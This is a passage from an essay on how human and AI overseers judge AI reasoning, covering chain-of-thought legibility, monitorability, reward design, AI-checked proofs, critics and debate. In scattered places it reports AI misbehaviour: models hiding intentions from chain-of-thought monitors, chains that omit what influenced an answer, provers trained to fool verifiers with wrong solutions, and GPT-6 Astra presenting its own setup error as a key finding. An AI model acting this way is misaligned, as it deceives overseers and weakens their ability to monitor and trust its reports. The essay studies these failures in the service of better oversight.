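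People can also misread how the parts of a chain fit together. For *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 grade-school math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence to see whether its meaning changed. They then gave 80 university-educated people 50 questions each, asking which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on.

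Participants scored 29% on average, when guessing would get 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Taking more time didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right about 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's chains but 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to know why a model wrote something, but it is less clear that it matters for checking whether the reasoning is sound. In one example, the model's statement that each sprint is 60 meters depended on the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence changed how the model phrased its next thought. A reader who instead picks the sentence containing the number is wrong about what influenced the model but can still follow the math.

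Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had to find errors in chains of thought. They described long chains as overwhelming and had trouble following self-corrections. Some focused on the initial plan, others on key assumptions or signs of difficulty, such as repetition. They checked doubtful steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew. Readers who rely on what they already know will tend to doubt a correct step they have never heard of, even when a search could confirm it.

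### Rating the steps as well as the answer

If training rewards only the final answer, a strange step is not penalized as long as it leads to the right result. If overseers rate each step, they can object to the step itself. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues (2023), people rated the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. Such ratings can catch a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. But *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), points out that this supervision is expensive.

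How much an unfamiliar step lowers a chain's score depends on how the developer combines the ratings of its steps. In an invented example, a chain has 19 ordinary steps, each of which the overseer thinks is 98% likely to be correct, and one correct but unfamiliar step that the overseer rates at 60%.

| How the developer combines the ratings | Score with the unfamiliar step | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
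| Multiply them | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Average them | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Suppose the unfamiliar step raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Keeping the step then adds 0.10 points on average. If the developer adds the multiplied score to the reward with a weight above about 0.37, the model earns more by dropping the step. With the averaged score, the weight would have to exceed 5. Multiplying also penalizes every extra step slightly, even a familiar one.

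### Training models to be easy to check

Rewarding only the answer can make a model's solutions harder to follow. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model on grade-school math, rewarding correct answers but not clarity. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. They were reliable at the start of training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on.

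To fix this, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger one, the prover, was trained to write either correct solutions that the verifier accepted or wrong ones that fooled it. After several rounds, the verifier was harder to fool. Contractors could check the honest solutions as easily as before training, but they became worse at spotting the deliberately wrong ones, whose flaws had become subtler.

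The legible prover ended up far more accurate than it had been at the start, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the model had to work out the answer and present it in the same text.

The method worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. When the two models were the same size, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable, possibly because the verifier was too weak to check anything.

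### Would a reward for readable steps discourage unfamiliar ones?

The reward that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues could discourage a correct but unusual solution. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in its batch. When the prover's job was to be helpful, its reward was

- *v*, if the solution was correct and *v* was above zero;
- −*v*, if the solution was wrong and *v* was above zero;
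- −1, if *v* was zero or below, whether or not the solution was correct.

If the prover uses a valid but unusual method and the verifier scores the solution 0.1 below average, the reward is −1. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average gets −0.5, so training favors the more convincing wrong solution over the valid one. The researchers also tried a reward that always ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, but training went less well.

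Their formal definition of a checkable model allows the same outcome. It requires the verifier to accept every solution the helpful prover writes and reject every wrong one. The verifier doesn't have to accept all correct solutions, so a prover could meet the standard by using only methods the verifier already recognizes.

Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure whether unusual methods actually became rarer. Grade-school math has fairly standard solutions, so there were few unusual ones to lose. The verifier also learned from solutions with known answers, so it could learn to accept a strange method if the prover kept reaching correct answers with it. Most human raters don't get this kind of correction. A rater who has never heard of ACE inhibitors, for example, gets it only if somebody looks up the claim.

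Some overseers err in the opposite direction and accept technical claims that are wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models judge analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously approved one analysis that made an exotic argument that hidden null characters could make a program write past the end of its memory. An expert rejected that analysis because the functions involved all stop at the same character.

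Li and colleagues then required the jury to quote evidence from the code for every condition that a flaw depends on. Under this rubric, the jury labelled almost none of the analyses correct, although about half of the main model's analyses were correct. Requiring evidence for every step can make a credulous overseer reject good reasoning along with bad, whether or not the reasoning is unusual.

Some measures of legibility would discourage extra steps by design. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) partly measures legibility by how short a chain is, how little it repeats itself and how rarely it changes direction. Cutting a 50-token remark about blood pressure drugs from a 1,000-token chain raises the length score by about 5%, whether or not the remark was useful. Mentioning the drugs and then ruling them out may also count as a change of direction. The same study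 tests whether a weaker model can continue a partly finished chain. This is a better measure for this purpose because deleting a necessary step should make the task harder.

Rewarding readable steps could plausibly lead a model to use fewer unfamiliar ones, but there is no direct evidence that it does. A simple test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a reward for readability and one without, on problems that have both a standard and an unusual solution, and then count how often each copy uses the unusual one.

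### Whether developers grade chains of thought

Developers have a separate reason to be careful about grading chains of thought. Davies and Bearman, citing Bowen Baker and colleagues, warn that penalizing particular content in a chain can lead a model to hide a bad intention without changing its behavior. The overseer is then less able to detect that intention from the chain.

Similarly, if overseers dislike a correct consideration, the model might keep using it to reach good answers but write down a more conventional argument. Coverage would fall while accuracy and legibility stayed high. This extrapolates from Baker and colleagues, who studied misbehavior rather than unusual reasoning.

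OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has sometimes done so by accident. It investigated and found no clear sign that the affected models had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out subtler effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* concludes that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would have had without it. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it is "fairly confident" this newer model faced no significant direct pressure on its chain of thought.

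Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish measurements of their models' reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's system cards report that "unfaithful thinking", where the chain doesn't reflect the model's actual reasoning, is consistently present but less common in more powerful models. Google DeepMind describes its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its chains remain legible. A chain can evidently stay readable while becoming less useful to an overseer.

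Davies and Bearman recommend that all developers disclose five things: access to chains for outside experts, legibility, faithfulness, how often monitors miss harmful behavior, and how much reading the chain helps monitors. These disclosures would be a clear improvement, but none would directly show outsiders whether a developer had graded chains during training. The list also includes a score for legibility but not for coverage, although some of the proposed faithfulness tests would reveal gaps.

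### Shorter chains and missing evidence

The clearest recent sign of lost coverage comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI tested it with the evaluation suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues). Astra works on a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about Astra's behavior. For example, the researchers might add a hint to the prompt and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything.

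When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the overall gap to Astra's shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The gap mostly disappeared among longer chains. Monitors that saw only actions and output did better on Astra than on Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse.

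In two of the tests, the gap remained even for long chains. The researchers changed the prompt in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave reasons that seemed independent of the change. A reader would find such a chain clear and would not know that it left out an important influence on the answer. In one of these tests, about patients' opinions on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than the older model's did.

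If OpenAI is right that nobody graded Astra's chains to any significant extent, overseers' dislike of unfamiliar reasoning doesn't explain why the chains became less informative. Astra may simply have less need to write its reasoning down. It can do far more without any chain of thought than earlier models, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way has grown about tenfold. Emmons and colleagues assume that a model has to write out its reasoning on hard problems, but as models improve, fewer problems are hard enough to require it.

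This makes a preference for comfortable reasoning riskier than it used to be. When a model must write out a strange step to get the right answer, omitting the step makes the answer worse, which counteracts readers' objections to it. Even a mild penalty could remove the step from view if the model can take it silently, because the answer no longer depends on writing it out.

Overseers still need chains they can read, because a correct point they can't understand is as useless to them as one the model never wrote down. Kirchner's contractors became worse at judging solutions once the writing deteriorated. Emmons and colleagues recommend measuring legibility and coverage but not training on either, because a model might learn to raise the scores without becoming easier to monitor.

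Kirchner and colleagues suggest another option, which is to leave the original reasoning alone and train a second model to turn it into a clear justification. This would keep readers' preferences from shaping the original, but the second model could still learn to leave out whatever readers dislike. Readers probably wouldn't notice, because participants in Bhambri's study reported fewer gaps in the summaries than in the full traces. A person or another model would still have to compare the justification with the original.

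## What happens to correct reasoning that looks strange

A correct but unusual idea can be lost because the model never produces it or because a person overrules it. It can also survive because something other than a reader's opinion, such as a proof checker or the result of a game, shows that it is right. Most of the famous cases are of this last kind, so they are a biased sample, since good ideas that people reject go unnoticed if nothing ever proves those people wrong.

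### Move 37

The best-known strange idea from an AI is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would normally expect to give away too much territory. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating on the game, couldn't tell whether the move was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said "It's not a human move", but soon found it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and later lost the game.

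One part of AlphaGo, trained on human games to predict people's moves, put the chance of a person playing this move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search and its estimates of who would win, which had improved through games against itself, favored the move. If DeepMind had trained it on experts' ratings of single moves, AlphaGo might well have learned to avoid this one.

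But the commentators' doubts had no effect on the game, because a DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones wherever the program chose. Two games later, Lee played a move that, by AlphaGo's estimate, a human also had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. AlphaGo then made several odd moves that were mistakes, and lost. An overseer who vetoed every strange move would have blocked AlphaGo's brilliant move in the second game and some of its bad ones in the fourth.

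Go players took up AI ideas quickly. Before AlphaGo, teachers discouraged students from invading a corner at the "3-3 point" early in the game, but professionals began doing it routinely after they saw AI programs do it. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues compared about 750,000 professional moves from before and after a strong Go program became publicly available. Moves improved, especially early in the game and among younger players. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 and found that players made better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves were good more often than before.

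Both teams used a Go program to judge the quality of moves, so some of the improvement is just players agreeing more with programs. This is a minor limitation, since the programs beat everyone. A bigger one is that Go players can test an odd move by playing it out against a program and seeing who wins, while an annotator who reads an odd remark about a cough has no such test.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

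Chess players can also learn ideas from outside their own tradition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, without human examples (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025). They searched its internal representations for patterns that affected its choice of moves. They kept those that human games didn't capture well and that they could teach to another neural network, then picked positions that illustrated each one.

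Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things that people don't yet know but can learn.

The study had four players and no comparison group, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers had also discarded any idea they couldn't teach to a network, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaZero's least teachable ideas. The grandmasters knew the moves came from a program far stronger than they were, which gave them good reason to study a strange move until it made sense. An overseer usually has to decide first whether the AI deserves that much effort.

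### When doctors overrule a correct AI

Most of the controlled evidence on people rejecting correct advice comes from medicine. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, although the AI had used the same X-rays they had.

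Ethan Goh and colleagues found a similar shortfall in 2024, when they gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt written by the researchers. Some physicians may have rejected good suggestions, but others may never have received them, because they wrote their own prompts, which were not as good as the researchers' prompt.

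Doctors also accept bad advice. In 2021, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-ray advice written by human experts, and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it carried the AI label. But inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse whichever label it had. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% to about 62% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model.

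These experiments show that clinicians often fail to use correct advice, but not that they reject it because it is strange. To test that, researchers would have to give clinicians equally correct suggestions that differ in how expected they are.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer because its trial involved rare diseases. Nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with a suspected inherited heart condition. Each patient had one assessment by a cardiologist working alone and one by a cardiologist who could read and question the analysis of AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. Specialists in these diseases then compared the two assessments without knowing which was which.

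| | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists preferred this assessment (20.6% were ties) | 32.7% | 46.7% |
| Important content missing | 37.4% | 17.8% |
| Clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |

The specialists seem to have preferred the AMIE-assisted assessments because these left out less. They flagged some of these assessments for excessive detail and "diagnostic overreach", but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often an assessment contained extra content. So these expert overseers noticed omissions and cared about them, which is evidence against the idea that overseers penalize unfamiliar content more than missing content.

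The general cardiologists' comments are more mixed. They valued AMIE's detailed information on rare conditions and said that it made them reconsider their first assessment. But their list of its hallucinations included diagnostic claims that contradicted their own opinion, along with actual fabrications, such as a heart muscle abnormality that appeared in no imaging report. When a claim about a rare disease contradicts a generalist's opinion, the claim may be wrong, but it may also be a correction the generalist needs.

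We can't tell from the trial how often cardiologists dismissed a correct suggestion, because those suggestions never reached the final assessment and the specialists had no chance to object. O'Sullivan and colleagues could find out by showing the specialists every claim that the cardiologists called a hallucination, without saying who made it.

### Proofs that computers checked first

A computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has yet understood. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every step follows from earlier ones.

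According to the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the proof met four conditions:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
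- The proof is valid according to several checking programs. Two of these come with their own proof that they can't accept a false result, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by the evening of the release, all 175,187 modules had compiled and one independently written checker had gone through the full proof in under 28 minutes.

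Understanding the proof took longer than checking it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to his own successful check and to a guide for human readers that he wrote with the help of three AI systems. By November 22, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, including some inputs taken from the Lean code. So the mathematicians who accepted the proof that weekend did so before anyone had published a complete account that a person could follow.

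Unlike human overseers, a proof checker always rejects a proof that is missing a necessary step, and it accepts valid steps even if they are unfamiliar. People still had to judge whether the formal statement matched what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. But that statement is short and familiar, so they could do this well without understanding the strange part of the proof.

### A hypothesis refuted by an algorithm nobody can use

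A month earlier, AI systems had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from many short clauses can be true. The hypothesis was that any method for solving 3-SAT with *n* variables needs time of at least 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)), up to constants in the exponent. For any *c* above zero, that exponent is smaller than *cn* once *n* is large enough.

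Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the hypothesis "toast" in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), though he said he hadn't verified the proof himself. That is a big change from his usual practice. A week earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), he explained that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise.

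Lean was only one reason to believe the result. Anthropic had released its own refutation, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. We can't tell how much each contributed to Fortnow's confidence. The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer example of people believing a proof because a machine checked it, since no simpler proof existed when the Lean community certified it.

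Anyone who tested the algorithm by running it would have concluded that it was ordinary brute force. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version with OpenAI's best bound searches every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input, so only a proof could show that the algorithm is more than brute force. Szeider also read the formal statement that Lean had checked and found that it correctly states the result with a slightly weaker bound.

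The site that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it "Human understanding: some parts". Reviewers would rarely approve ordinary AI output that people understood only in part, but the Lean proof made it reasonable to approve this paper.

### Making the proofs shorter

Once people knew these proofs were correct, they began to shorten them. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same theorems, and Rubinstein reports that it passed all his checks the next day. They also posted a "readable edition" meant for people, which is about four times as long at 300,000 lines, so a shorter proof isn't always easier to read.

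To simplify the argument about the exponential time hypothesis, O'Donnell and Kintali accepted weaker bounds. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas were their own, but that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and possible proofs. The same kind of AI that produces unfamiliar arguments can therefore help people restate them in familiar terms.

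Knowing that an argument is correct probably makes people more willing to do this work. Early in October, OpenAI released 712 mathematics papers at once, and readers complained that they were badly written. Fortnow points out that first versions of human proofs are often messy too. As a graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had checked every step. When his advisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He didn't really understand the result until years later, when he helped write a different proof.

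Few questions can be settled by proof, but some can be tested by experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, in a language model. Benchmark scores determined which methods worked, so an idea could succeed without seeming plausible to a reader. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

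A committee might have rejected some of the winning methods, although nobody tested that. Benchmarks also miss some things, and an automatic check can reject correct work as readily as a person can, as happened with the test suites that rejected valid programs.

### Ideas that never appear

Checkers can't approve an idea that the model never produces. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to discover a new technique for training models. The test compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The agents' best results achieved at most 15% of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The score came from measured performance, so overseers' dislike of strange ideas can't have lowered it directly. Earlier training on human ratings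 might have made the agents more conventional, but the task may also have been too hard for them.

If human ratings were the main reason why models avoid unusual solutions, training with automatic checks should leave variety intact. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that it often doesn't. They compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct:

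pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them when each had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

Both results can be true. Suppose, for example, that a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. With a single attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 26% to about 48%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second.

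Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that base models given hundreds of attempts often reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the team counted only correct answers whose reasoning was also correct, the trained models stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. Fang Wu and colleagues (2025) found that training added some correct solutions but usually lost more.

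These results can be consistent if short training on a narrow set of problems mostly concentrates a model on what it can already do, while longer and more varied training can add new abilities. The later evidence on diversity is also mixed. The automatic-reward stage slightly raised diversity in one of the two Olmo 3 models described earlier and slightly lowered it in the other.

### How a perfect checker can narrow a model

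Narrowing can happen even if the checker never makes a mistake. Take a model that chooses between several methods, where method *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, known as policy gradient, training adjusts a score for each method, and the probabilities follow from the scores. The score of method *i* changes at a rate proportional to

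*p*ᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

where *r̄* is the model's average reward. The rate depends on *p*ᵢ because a model gets more practice with the methods it uses more. If a common method and a rare one are both correct, the common one's score therefore rises faster.

Suppose the model starts with a common correct method that it uses 40% of the time and a rare correct method that it uses 10% of the time, and is wrong the rest of the time. Following the rule from there gives these results:

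| Overall accuracy | Common correct method | Rare correct method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 90% | 82% | 8% | 10 to 1 |
| 99% | 96% | 3% | 30 to 1 |

The checker rewards both methods equally, and no person has expressed a preference for either, but the rare method still loses most of its share. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in RLHF, would work against this loss. In real models, learning from one method or problem also affects others, so the actual numbers will differ.

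Human raters therefore can't be the only reason models settle on a few conventional solutions. If raters prefer typical answers, their ratings would have the same effect. They could also remove a rare method that works better than the common one, whereas an accurate checker would tend to favor the better method. To separate the two causes, researchers could train copies of one model on the same problems, some with an automatic check and some with human ratings, and count how often each copy uses a rare correct method.

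### Graders who dislike conventional work

Some human overseers penalize a lack of originality. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard. Like the journal editors who favored novel manuscripts, the graders wanted new ideas. They faulted the models for reusing existing ones and for failing to pick out the key findings.

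*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests that shows why a grader shouldn't reward surprise for its own sake. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have been surprising and important if true. A grader who understood the setup could see the error, but one who judged the report by how interesting it sounded might have given it extra marks.

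The graders also objected to excess. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 put so much information into a chart that it was no longer clear, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The best models in that round met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count every such result as a failed task because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

These graders were much more like the heart specialists than crowd workers comparing chatbot answers, because they had done the tasks themselves and knew what a good result looked like. A model trained on their scores would be rewarded less for playing safe. But Hong and colleagues say this kind of evaluation takes more work than most benchmarks, and training on preferences can require tens of thousands of comparisons.

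## Ways to help human overseers weigh both kinds of error

Developers can't have a specialist grade every answer, so researchers have looked for ways to get better judgments from existing raters. Most of these methods help raters notice what is missing, while fewer help them recognize a correct point they have never heard of.

### Separate scores for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers mark three kinds of fault separately to capture the reasons behind a rating. Each worker read a question, some relevant passages and a model's answer. They marked phrases that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and phrases that were false or unverifiable, then said whether the answer as a whole lacked information. If it did, they marked the sentences in the passages that contained the missing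 facts.

The researchers trained a reward model on each of the three kinds of fault and added the rewards together, with adjustable weights. People then compared answers to 200 questions from a model trained on this combined reward and a model trained on overall preferences. They judged the first model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. On overall quality, they rated the first model's answers better in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Marking up one answer took about six minutes, as long as comparing four answers, so the method gives more detail about fewer answers.

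Separate scores don't necessarily help unfamiliar points. This form put unverifiable facts in the same category as false ones, so a true remark that didn't appear in the passages could count as an error. The relevance model also had trouble with background information. All 20 of the mistakes Wu and colleagues examined involved material that was related to the question but didn't directly answer it. Doubling the weight on relevance made answers about a third shorter, and also less complete and less factual. For open-ended questions, the form would need another category for claims the rater doesn't know how to judge.

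In a later version of the idea, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted good and bad parts of an answer and ticked a category for each. Different annotators often highlighted different things, partly because nobody had asked them to mark every strength and weakness, so an unmarked sentence isn't necessarily one the annotator approved of. Annotators also can't highlight a fact that is missing from the answer, so it helped that Wu's workers could mark it in the passages.

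Experts may need less prompting to mention gaps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a system's answers to questions about research papers. All ten complained about some kind of missing content before the researchers suggested any categories. This counts against the idea that overseers ignore omissions, although we can't tell from it how many omissions the experts missed.

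### AI critics

An AI critic is a model that lists possible flaws in an answer for a person to consider. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested one on summaries of stories and articles. Raters wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, either alone or with eight suggestions from the critic. The table covers summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. That writer also judged whether the raters' criticisms were valid. The last row follows from the two above it.

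| | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid criticisms per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The critic added about two valid criticisms for every invalid one, and raters took only a little longer. The critic's help also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

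Most of the critic's comments were about missing content, and raters' own lists also grew most in that category. This is compatible with the evidence that LLM judges are bad at spotting omissions, because every summary leaves something out, and a critic that has to produce eight complaints can easily find a minor omission. Naming the one omission that matters is harder, and the models that reviewed answer keys for Chen and colleagues mostly failed at it. Critics therefore seem to raise omissions readily when they have the source text, but we can't conclude that they catch serious omissions as often as serious errors.

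McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. Contractors planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, described each one, and then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about fifty minutes on each task.

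A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that don't exist. To control this trade-off, the researchers sampled 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized.

A larger λ favors longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data. They also had contractors edit the critic's list. The edited critiques covered serious problems about as well as the critic's own, with fewer false complaints. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments but less often added new ones, so this editing is probably better at removing false complaints than at adding problems the critic missed.

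Critics can also find faults that a first rater missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless", and asked people to recheck those in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the critic selecting which answers to recheck, but that selection is itself useful.

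A critic's comment can itself be unfamiliar. A rater who has never heard that ACE inhibitors cause coughs may dismiss a critic that says an answer should have mentioned it. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs with known descriptions partly because contractors struggle to check obscure claims and to notice what a critique misses. Researchers could do the same for omissions by deleting an important consideration from a good answer and rewarding critics that name it.

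In a later study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed either an AI's answers or its critiques of those answers. On one set of math problems from Chinese exams, the AI answered 46.1% correctly. People who assessed its answers reached 53.1%, and those who assessed its critiques reached 56.3%.

Too much AI help can make raters careless. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI fact-checking assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on the items the assistant got wrong. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes showing raters AI critiques but warns that a persuasive explanation could lead them to always defer. An AI critic that confidently calls an unusual point irrelevant could therefore lead raters to penalize it more.

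### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Debate could help with both kinds of error because each debater gains by pointing out what the other left out and has several turns to defend an unfamiliar point.

Two recent experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and let judges question the debaters.

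| Share of judges who chose the right answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy in both experiments, and the single adviser didn't. But the science result is weaker than it looks, because the groups had only 92 people (debate) and 80 people (adviser), and the debate group happened to start well below 50%. Afterwards, the debate group was only 9 points ahead of the adviser group, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. The COVID-19 experiment had 448 sessions of each type, but only 68 people took part. Each session took about 11 minutes, which is a long time for one true-or-false judgment.

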